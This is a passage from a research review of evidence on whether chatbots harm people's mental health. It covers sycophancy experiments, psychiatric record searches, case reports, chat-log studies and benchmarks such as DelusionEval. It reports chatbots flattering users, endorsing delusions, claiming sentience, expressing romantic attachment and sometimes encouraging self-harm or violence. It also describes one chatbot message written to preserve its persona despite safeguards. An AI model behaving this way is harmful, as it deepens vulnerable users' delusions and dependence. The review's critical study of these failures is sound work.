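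A self-help book would have been the natural choice for the neutral group, since it can't take sides in a reader's own quarrel. Even the "fixed" replies in these experiments were responses to one particular dispute. In ordinary life, a person would get such a reply only by describing the dispute to a friend, an advice columnist or a chatbot. So the flattering text needs interactivity to reach the person it flatters, even if reading it once is enough to affect them.

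The experiments separate the effects of agreement and friendliness, which the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues could not do. In the first written experiment, half the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. On this evidence, a chatbot's excessive agreement is a greater danger to someone's judgement than its warmth.

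In the second written experiment, the researchers told participants that either a person or an AI had written the reply, although an AI had written all of them. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced them just as much. A label that says "written by AI" is therefore unlikely to help. But the researchers told participants only who had written the reply, not how it was biased, so a more specific warning that chatbots flatter might still help, as it did for the simulated users of Chandra and colleagues.

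Few participants would have noticed the bias. They rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, and those who discussed their own conflicts were 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot that agreed with them. Many called the chatbot "objective" or "fair", and sycophancy had a larger effect on those who saw it as objective. A company that trained its model on such ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

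### Using the same power to correct people

Chatbots can talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them. In the best-known example, cited by Walter, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used conversations with AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and they describe the reduction as durable. A later study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), found that such conversations made people believe misinformation less but didn't make them better at spotting it. People talked out of one false belief may therefore be just as likely to accept another.

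Persuasion doesn't seem to depend on lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it didn't become more persuasive. False claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. An honest chatbot could therefore probably correct people about as effectively as a dishonest one could mislead them.

Models are often less accurate when they are pushed to persuade. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to include as much information as possible, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A chatbot that used this approach to talk someone out of a health scare could replace one false belief with several new ones.

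The experiments by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so some of the difference in apologies may have arisen because the critical replies encouraged people to apologise. A chatbot that described the quarrel from the sister's side might persuade someone to apologise who would not have done so after reading a chapter on forgiveness. However, people liked the critical chatbot less and were less inclined to use it again.

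### From the laboratory to people in distress

The participants in these experiments were mostly well and had little at stake. In the 2025 preprint of their study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues explain that they asked for conflicts that were fairly minor, to avoid upsetting anybody, and ambiguous, so that opinions could move. A person in the middle of a divorce might be harder to influence because they have already taken a side, or easier because they are desperate to be told what to think.

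There is some reason to expect conversational AI to influence people in distress more than others. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which people who were less sure of their own judgement deferred more readily to a language model's advice than to a human's, and depression and anxiety often make people unsure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy affected people with a wide range of personalities and backgrounds, and conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. That conclusion is fair, but they studied ordinary adults, so their results can't show how much more sycophancy affects people in a crisis.

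It is also unclear how the effects of repeated conversations add up. More than half of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions disappeared within a month, which suggests that one bad conversation usually does limited damage. Someone who returns to the subject every night would not give the effect time to fade, but they might get bored with the chatbot's arguments or notice that it always agrees.

The experiments are least informative about delusions. A one-point shift on a seven-point scale is very different from a conviction that one's colleagues are spies. People with delusions also tend to start the conversation already holding the suspicion, whereas most of the persuasion experiments tried to move people away from their starting point. Mehta and colleagues note that existing evidence had not yet established whether the chatbot's replies drive the delusional belief or whether the belief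 would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot replied. The laboratory results make the first explanation plausible, because they show that replies can change beliefs, but they don't show how often it is correct.

The experimental findings carry over better to relationships, because people in distress often ask about a partner, a parent or a friend. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that this effect develops over time. When participants could choose between styles of AI, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. An unrepaired quarrel matters less to someone with plenty of friends than to someone who is depressed and has only a sister to call. For the latter, even a small drop in willingness to apologise could mean losing the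 person most likely to notice that they are getting worse.

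## Clinical records, case reports and chat logs from real use

Researchers can't ethically try to make someone psychotic with a chatbot, so the evidence on the most severe harm comes from people who fell ill while using one. Psychiatrists have published case reports and searched patients' notes, and some users have shared their chat logs. These sources cover the vulnerable people and heavy use that trials mostly leave out. But the users chose to talk to a chatbot, often when they were already unwell, and nobody can observe how they would have fared with a book instead.

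### A search of Danish psychiatric notes

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of 10.7 million notes from the records of nearly 54,000 patients, everyone who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each that ChatGPT had suggested, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each of these notes and judged whether chatbot use might have contributed to the patient's symptoms.

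They thought chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The main problem was delusions for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six and an eating disorder for five. The other 16 had problems such as mania, obsessions, depression or anxiety. Some patients had used a chatbot compulsively to relieve their obsessions, as the theory of reassurance seeking would predict. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use a chatbot constructively, for example to learn about their symptoms or ease loneliness, and 20 who used one for practical tasks.

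The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the records, but that isn't the rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, also notes that some patients say they use a chatbot but not what they tell it. If one in ten of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, a much smaller share than surveys have found, that would be about 5,400 people, 43 times the number whose notes mention one.

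The notes can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good, either. A psychiatrist has more reason to write down that a chatbot agreed with a patient's delusion than that it explained a diagnosis well. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. Most of the harm probably does go unrecorded, but most harmless and helpful use must go unrecorded too.

The notes also don't establish cause. A patient who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night because they can't sleep. The researchers counted cases in which the chatbot was the subject of a delusion, and some of those patients might otherwise have had delusions about something else. Notes mentioning chatbots became more common over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

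### The Vanderbilt records

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) looked only at psychosis. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, they searched records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for words related to AI, selected those patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read their notes to see what part AI had played.

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
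|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Problems counted | Any mental health problem | Psychosis |
| Patients whom chatbot use may have harmed | 38, including 11 with delusions | 28 |
| Patients with other chatbot use | 32 constructive, 20 practical | 17 neutral |

The two studies found psychotic cases at similar rates, about 2 per 10,000 patients in Denmark and 1.3 per 10,000 at Vanderbilt. Bergson and colleagues describe their figure in one place as a share of everyone receiving mental health care and in another as a share of those diagnosed with psychosis. The arithmetic fits the first description, and the share among people with psychosis would be higher.

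The researchers sorted the 28 cases by the part the chatbot seemed to have played:

- In 18 cases it was an **amplifier**, which made existing symptoms worse.
- In six it was the **object** of the delusion, as when someone believes that the chatbot has supernatural powers.
- In three it was a **catalyst**, which set off symptoms in someone who had been healthy.
- One case fitted none of the categories.

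The catalyst cases are the most alarming and the hardest to establish, because a person can have early symptoms that nobody has written down.

Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of having used a chatbot. People have had delusions about new technology for at least a century, even when the technology couldn't respond to them. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis, points out that patients often believe the radio or television is talking to them. A psychiatrist can truthfully tell them it isn't, but can't truthfully tell a patient who uses a chatbot that the chatbot isn't talking to them.

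Of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of those with neutral chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that early psychosis is confusing, so people look for answers, and a chatbot supplies them. This fits the Bayesian model of spiralling, in which a sycophantic bot does most damage to someone who already half believes something. Another possible explanation is that clinicians ask more about recent events when a patient first becomes psychotic than when a patient they have known for years relapses.

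Bergson and colleagues note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. About 57% of the study period fell after that release, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. However, many more people were using ChatGPT by then, which could explain the excess even if the chatbot had not become more dangerous.

Clinicians' impressions differ. Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but none came. The Vanderbilt team searched its records because staff had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* summarises a New York Times survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, whose experiences were overwhelmingly negative. One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated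 after long conversations with AI. Clinicians who have seen such cases are probably more likely to talk to a newspaper.

### What single cases can show

Case reports contain details that a search of records can't provide. In the best-known one, *You're Not Crazy*, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis became convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. She had used a chatbot heavily after 36 hours without sleep. UCSF, where she was treated, reports that ChatGPT told her a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible, but also that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and that she was not crazy.

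No book could have given her that answer, because no author knew about her brother. But she was also short of sleep, took a prescribed stimulant and tended towards magical thinking. Karthik Sarma, one of her doctors, says heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of psychosis, a trigger for it, or something that makes it worse in people who were going to get ill anyway. Sarma illustrates the first possibility with a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, where nobody thinks the showers cause the mania.

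Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient often stop it, see if the problem goes away, and check if it returns when the patient takes the drug again. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes a case that came close to such a test of AI. The patient's symptoms came back when she was using AI but had also stopped her antipsychotic medication, so it's unclear which caused the relapse.

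A chatbot can also harm patients by turning them against treatment. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in a first psychotic episode who had improved little after six weeks of medication. He was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, which he called the only one who understood him. It had agreed with his fears about medication, and he had not been taking his tablets properly. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, explained his illness and helped him reconnect with people. A pamphlet against psychiatry might also have put him off his tablets, but he wouldn't have felt that it understood him.

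*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after using drugs. A chatbot contradicted the medical advice he had been given.

Some cases don't depend on a feedback loop. Abesadze and colleagues include the case of a 60-year-old man with no recorded psychiatric history who followed a chatbot's advice on replacing table salt. The substitute was toxic, and he developed paranoia and hallucinations. A careless diet book could have given him the same advice and poisoned many other readers as well.

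Adding up the cases in these reports can give a misleading total. Abesadze and colleagues refer to 35 cases, but these are publications, including opinion pieces, a survey of 1,004 students, the Danish study with its 38 patients, and a review of 36 cases from the media. The same person can also appear in a newspaper, a media review and a study of chat logs.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained conversations from 19 people. Some had answered a survey seeking volunteers whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people, and journalists referred a few. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

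The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages per person. If half of those came from the user, that is about 10,300 exchanges with a chatbot per person. In the two-week trial of Woebot, users of the generative version averaged 267 exchanges.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for the content of messages, such as a claim by the chatbot to be sentient or a suicidal thought from the user. They then used a language model, Gemini 3, to score how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human readers 78% of the time. Agreement was much lower for some codes, including the one for the chatbot misrepresenting its abilities.

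| What the message contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarises what the user has said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

Moore and colleagues give two different figures in their paper for the share of chatbot messages with some form of sycophancy, more than 70% and more than 80%. Both count summaries of what the user has said as sycophancy, though human counsellors also use these to show that they are listening. The 37.5% figure for claims of grand significance is better evidence that the chatbots were reinforcing people's delusions.

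After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or said the user had grand significance. The analysis accounted for how far into the conversation each message came.

This may mean that declarations of love keep people talking, or that people already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to receive one. The order of events suggests that users play a large part. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. One user repeatedly pasted in a message that the chatbot had written to preserve its personality despite safeguards. Another started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe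 that a character was real. Novels can also absorb readers, but their characters can't reply.

The logs also include 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in about 10%. One of the 19 people died by suicide. Another 82 messages were about violence towards others. The chatbot encouraged violence in 17% of these cases according to the paper's text, but in a third according to its chart. These messages came from a small group chosen because something had gone wrong, so the percentages don't apply to ChatGPT users in general.

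The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Many people have long, affectionate conversations with chatbots without obvious harm. If their logs contained just as much flattery and talk of sentience, those features would not explain why these 19 people became deluded. Most of the conversations whose model could be identified were with GPT-4o, so the findings may not apply to newer models.

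Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) found more positive accounts in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, which analysed 5,126 Reddit posts about using AI for emotional support. Most posts were neutral, and positive ones outnumbered negative ones. People who used AI for company were more likely to report dependence or worsening symptoms than people who used it to work on a problem. Some of the positive posts could be misleading, because someone in the middle of a delusion might also post that the chatbot was helping.

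### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI, the company with the most users, has also estimated the share of its users who show certain signs in a given week (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Raicu, who writes on internet ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the total at 800 million users a week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
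|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change considerably as its methods improve. It also explains that searching for something rare produces many false alarms. For example, if 5 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis, the software might detect 4 of them and wrongly flag 3 of the other 9,995. The total flagged would be 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%, and 3 of those 7 would be false alarms.

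Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% is the share of patients whose notes, over more than three years, suggested that a chatbot had made their psychosis worse. They write that it converges with OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI measured the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the cause.

### Why the base rate matters

None of OpenAI's numbers shows how many people ChatGPT made ill. To estimate that, we would need to know how many of the same users would have been ill without it.

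Estimates vary by country, but roughly 1 person in 250 has a psychotic disorder at any given time. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 3.2 million of them would have one even if the chatbot were harmless. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is less than a fifth of that, but many people with a psychotic disorder would not mention their symptoms to a chatbot in any given week. The 560,000 could therefore all be people who were already ill before using ChatGPT, though they could also include tens of thousands whom it made worse.

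New cases are more informative, but they have a base rate too. About 1 person in 4,000 develops psychosis for the first time each year. Among 800 million people, that is 200,000 a year, or nearly 4,000 a week. Some of them will have used ChatGPT heavily just beforehand, perhaps because they couldn't sleep or wanted an explanation for what was happening to them. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* reports that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins at these ages. So striking case reports would appear even if chatbots never caused psychosis.

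But the base rate can also hide a great deal of harm. If ChatGPT increased the number of new cases of psychosis among its users by 10%, that would be 20,000 extra people a year. A clinic that usually sees 100 first episodes a year would see 110 at most, and chance alone often changes such a number by 10. Psychiatrists like Torous would see no wave of patients. A trial with a few hundred users would probably have no cases, since the expected number would be less than one a year even with the increase.

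Suicidal intent also needs to be compared with a base rate. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT has a base rate of zero, in the sense that nobody can have it without using ChatGPT. Whether the attachment is harmful depends on what it replaces. The 1.2 million people may include some who have withdrawn from their friends and some who had no friends to begin with.

To measure the effect of chatbot use on psychosis, researchers would need to follow users and similar non-users over time and compare how many became ill. They would have to account for poor sleep, drug use and early symptoms, any of which could make people more likely both to use chatbots and to develop psychosis.

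### Lawsuits

Some of the most serious cases appear in lawsuits, which give only one side's account. Moore and colleagues report that seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 included allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Futurism describes an earlier suit by the family of a teenage boy who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. It also reports an allegation that ChatGPT strengthened a man's belief that his mother was helping to spy on him, and that he then killed her.

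Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight US state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages.

Court cases can produce useful evidence because they may make complete chat logs public. Harvard Gazette describes a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Court records showed that a chatbot had encouraged him when he said he was an assassin. A full log can show what the chatbot told him, but not whether he would have gone to Windsor without it. A court may also find that a company gave too little warning of a danger without estimating how many people the product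 harmed.

### Tessa before and after generative replies

Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, originally used prewritten replies to guide women through eight conversations on topics such as body image and exercise. It was changed to generate its replies while people were using it.

Even the scripted version of Tessa made mistakes. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, reviewed its conversations with 2,409 people. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies and gave everyone the same enthusiastic reply, so it congratulated a woman who said she had felt best when she was underweight. When another user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities.

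These failures came from too little interactivity, since Tessa gave the same praise whatever the user wrote. A workbook could print the same sentence after the same question, but it wouldn't look like a response to the reader's answer. The researchers replaced most of the praise with neutral remarks and added different replies for unhappy answers. They spent no more than 60 hours over six months reading the transcripts. After making many of these changes, they reviewed 26,305 user comments and found only minor errors.

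Tessa then did well in a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). MDedge reports that 352 women used Tessa and 348 went on a waiting list. According to HMP Global Learning Network, concerns about weight and body image fell more among Tessa users after three and six months. The trial had no group doing the same lessons on paper.

Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in 2022 Cass, the company that ran the chatbot Tessa, added a feature that could generate new answers. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa gave her tips on healthy eating and then on losing weight, including targets for how much to eat and how fast to lose weight. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which offered Tessa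 to the public, took it down within a day of receiving her screenshots. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, reports that the shutdown came less than a week after NEDA announced plans to replace its helpline staff with Tessa.

Cass and NEDA disagree about who was responsible. Cass says the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract, while NEDA says it was never told about the upgrade and would not have approved it. Tessa had already told another user to avoid unhealthy snacks in October 2022. Cass says this advice came from the original script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that wrote the script, denies that. Michigan Public doesn't report how many users received dieting advice or whether any became ill because of it.

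The weight-loss tips appear in many diet books. A diet book's author can't know that a particular reader has an eating disorder, but Maxwell had mentioned eating disorders in her first message. Tessa could have used that information, but it still gave advice that suited a different person. The case also shows how quickly trial evidence can go out of date, because the public was using a product that the trial hadn't tested, with the same name as the one that had passed.

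### When published text has done harm

Fixed text has its own record of severe harm, which researchers have studied for much longer. David Phillips, in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), found that suicides rose after newspapers covered a suicide prominently. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled later studies in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020) and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. They found no clear effect from general reporting about suicide.

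Books can have a similar effect. In 1991 an American author published a guide for terminally ill people who wanted to end their lives. Marzuk and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1993 that deaths in New York City by one of the methods it described rose from 8 to 33 in the year after publication. The total number of suicides didn't rise significantly, so the book probably influenced how some people died, but there is less evidence that it increased the number of suicides.

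Websites that promote eating disorders are closer to self-help material, because they give people advice on how to change themselves. In *What does viewing a pro-anorexia website do?* (2007), Bardone-Cone and Cass randomly assigned 235 female students to look at a pro-anorexia website, a fashion website or one about home decoration. Those who saw the pro-anorexia site felt worse afterwards and thought of themselves as heavier. The researchers had built this site for the experiment, so it didn't respond to its readers. Real ones often have forums, so some of their harm may come from other users' replies. Chatbots can take on the same role. The review by Abesadze and colleagues includes a chatbot character that promoted extreme dieting and that about 14,000 users had engaged with.

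Static text can therefore contribute to a death or make someone feel worse about their body. With both static text and chatbots, most people come away unharmed, the worst outcomes probably involve people who were already vulnerable, and nobody can be sure that a particular person would otherwise have been safe.

The evidence on published text is stronger in one respect. A news report has a date, so researchers can count deaths across a whole population before and after it, and the earlier period supplies the base rate that OpenAI's estimates lack. Such comparisons are harder with chatbots, because people use them privately and at different times. But a model update also has a date, so OpenAI could check whether signs of psychosis or mania became more common during the few days in April 2025 when its unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use. Many effects would take longer to appear,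 though.

The most important difference is that newspaper editors can't know which readers are suicidal. Everyone gets the same article, so editors can make it safer for all readers by leaving out the suicide method. Many chatbot users in the logs had said they were suicidal, and the chatbot's next message could help or harm them. Most chatbots also produce that message without an editor seeing it first.

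The Danish and Vanderbilt studies searched for chatbots but not for books, so they can't show which appears more often in the notes of people who got worse. Researchers could search the same notes for self-help books, websites and forums. Staff probably don't routinely ask about those either, but the results would at least show whether chatbots are mentioned more often.

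## Tests of chatbot replies in long conversations

Researchers can send the same message to several chatbots, either at the start of a conversation or late in it, and score the replies. Chat logs don't allow these comparisons because each log records only what one chatbot wrote to one person. The tests put no patient at risk, so they can cover the delusional and suicidal conversations that trials mostly leave out.

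Tests of long conversations can also help measure what interaction adds. When someone opens a new conversation and asks a question, the model usually has only that question to work from. Its first reply is close to a page of text on the subject, although it fits the question better than most pages would. By the hundredth reply, the model is responding to everything that it and the user have written so far. If harmful replies are more common by then than at the start, the increase is a risk that static text doesn't have.

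### Two ways to misread a long conversation

A long conversation can contain more harmful replies than a short one just because it has more replies. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of being harmful, however long the conversation is. The chance of at least one harmful reply in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. That risk matters to the user, but a book with a 5% chance of bad advice on each page would carry the same risk over 20 pages. To show that interaction makes replies worse, researchers have to find that the chance of harm per reply rises as the conversation goes on.

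Some tests can't easily show whether a chatbot's replies get worse as a conversation goes on. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a simulated patient presses a chatbot for up to 20 turns, each consisting of a user message and the reply, and the test stops at the first reply that oversteps a boundary. The share of conversations with a breach therefore can't fall as conversations get longer, whether or not the replies get worse.

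Users' messages also change during a conversation and can become harder to answer. For example, someone may begin by describing a hard week at work and end by saying that their family are actors. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) collected real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply followed the researchers' rules and a later one broke them. These cases show that a good first reply doesn't guarantee good later ones, but the later messages may have been harder to answer. The best way to isolate the effect of the earlier conversation is to keep the last message the same and change only what came before it.

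### One message, three histories

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five models. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. Lee came to believe the world was a computer simulation, while the chatbot took the name Anima and claimed it was becoming conscious.

The researchers then sent each model 12 worrying messages with none of this history, with the first 50 turns or with all 116. In one message, Lee wants to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he wants to cut off his family. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and on four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help.

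GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 with no history, and its change with length was not quite statistically significant. The other two models, GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5, became safer. Both scored higher on protective behaviour when they had some history, and GPT-5.2 Instant's risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns.

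GPT-4o denied being conscious when it had no conversation history, but described itself as an emergent mind after the full conversation. GPT-5.2 changed in roughly the opposite direction. At first it sometimes treated Lee's claims as metaphor, but after 50 turns it refused to help him test reality and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed.

A long history therefore gives a model more to go along with and more evidence that something is wrong, while a static page has neither. Based on these results, interaction can increase or reduce risk in the same conversation, depending on the model.

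The study used one fictional user's history and collected one reply for each combination of model, message and length. When the researchers repeated two of the combinations five times each, the replies mostly took the same position, so chance probably doesn't explain the large gaps between models. The models might have ranked differently with another fictional user.

### DelusionEval: histories from real users

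*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used real conversation histories from 18 of the people whose chat logs the previous section described. The test has 677 histories, 589 of them unique, each up to 20 messages long. After each user message, the tested model received the real conversation so far and wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed a particular behaviour. The test then discarded the reply and continued with the original transcript.

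The 16 behaviours fall into five groups: sycophancy, delusional content, attachment to the user, encouraging harm and discouraging harm. The table shows three behaviours for some of the models.

| | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
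| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

These percentages don't show how often the models behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers chose each history for containing the behaviour. That choice also helps explain why GPT-4o did so much better than the original chatbot, even though the original was GPT-4o in most cases. If researchers pick a model's worst replies and ask it the same things again, the new replies will usually be milder. Moore and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's memory and standing instructions, which the test left out, also made the original replies worse.

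A test of the effect of length gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The second figure comes only from conversations with at least 350 earlier messages, which may have been harder cases.

A longer history also usually contains more bad replies for the model to copy. The researchers tried to separate this from length with a regression:

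chance of the behaviour = a + b × (extra messages ÷ 100) + c × (share of earlier replies that already showed it)

In a regression that held the share of earlier bad replies constant, each extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on encouraging harm. So GPT-5.4 seems to get worse in long conversations not only because it copies its earlier behaviour, though other differences in the content of the longer conversations could explain the result.

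This seems to conflict with GPT-5.2 becoming safer as Lee's history grew. Both findings could be right, because GPT-5.2 improved between no history and 50 turns, whereas GPT-5.4 often already had many messages of context before the researchers added more. A model may need a few dozen messages to detect a problem, then become less reliable over the next few hundred. Lee's conversation also follows a delusion as it grows step by step, while the real logs mix delusions with poems, business plans and everyday matters, which may make the warning signs harder to detect.

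### A simulated user for each disorder

Lee and the 18 people in DelusionEval mostly represent one kind of problem. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of problems with 30 simulated users. Each had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six intentions, such as getting a belief confirmed, seeking reassurance or getting approval for something risky.

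Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to provoke a safety failure. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns. Claude models then scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including reinforcing false beliefs, mishandling self-harm and inviting dependence.

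Overall concern was highest with psychosis and mania and lowest with OCD. Concern scores were significantly lower when the simulated user was a psychologically healthy adult with the same six intentions. The chatbots' behaviour was therefore more worrying with vulnerable users, and the scores don't just reflect a judge biased against chatbots.

Scores were low for OCD and for users who wanted reassurance, but ten turns may be too few to reveal the harm. If the theory of reassurance seeking is right, the harm builds up over far more requests than that.

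Risk grew over the turns, most steeply with mania and psychosis, although some conversations stayed safe and others recovered. But the simulated users also pushed harder as the conversations went on, so the researchers ran two further experiments to find out what caused the rise. Both started from the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more for concern.

In the first test, researchers rewrote the user's preceding message more calmly and had the chatbot answer again. The new reply was much less concerning, so a good part of the rise in concern came from what the user had just said. In the second test, they kept the user's message, replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were about 0.4 points less concerning, and the difference lasted for at least five turns.

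Of these tests, the second experiment comes closest to showing a feedback loop, because changing one reply changed the replies that followed. However, the effect was small on a ten-point scale, and a language model played the user, as in the paranoia simulation in *Technological folie à deux*.

Long conversations seem to harm a chatbot's replies less when the user isn't pressuring it. In *EmoHarbor* (2026), one model held ordinary supportive conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The quality of its replies fell only slightly, though they became noticeably more repetitive. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested factual questions and found that the effect of length depended on how the conversation was structured. Some deterioration may also be unrelated to flattery or delusion. *EUDAIMONIA* cites a study in which models did 39% worse on tasks, on average, when the instructions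 arrived over several turns.

### Twenty thousand real conversations

Most simulated users are designed to be in trouble. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied what real users do with Ash, a generative chatbot built for mental health support. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs four of the six authors.

The first tests used four standard sets of messages, and the results depended heavily on the set. On two sets, Ash and the general-purpose models all behaved safely nearly 100% of the time. On another, 6.2% of Ash's replies were potentially harmful, compared with 18% to 52% for the other models.

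The researchers then took a random sample of 20,000 real conversations with the chatbot Ash from September and December 2025. Software flagged 800 of these for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80, and Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those.

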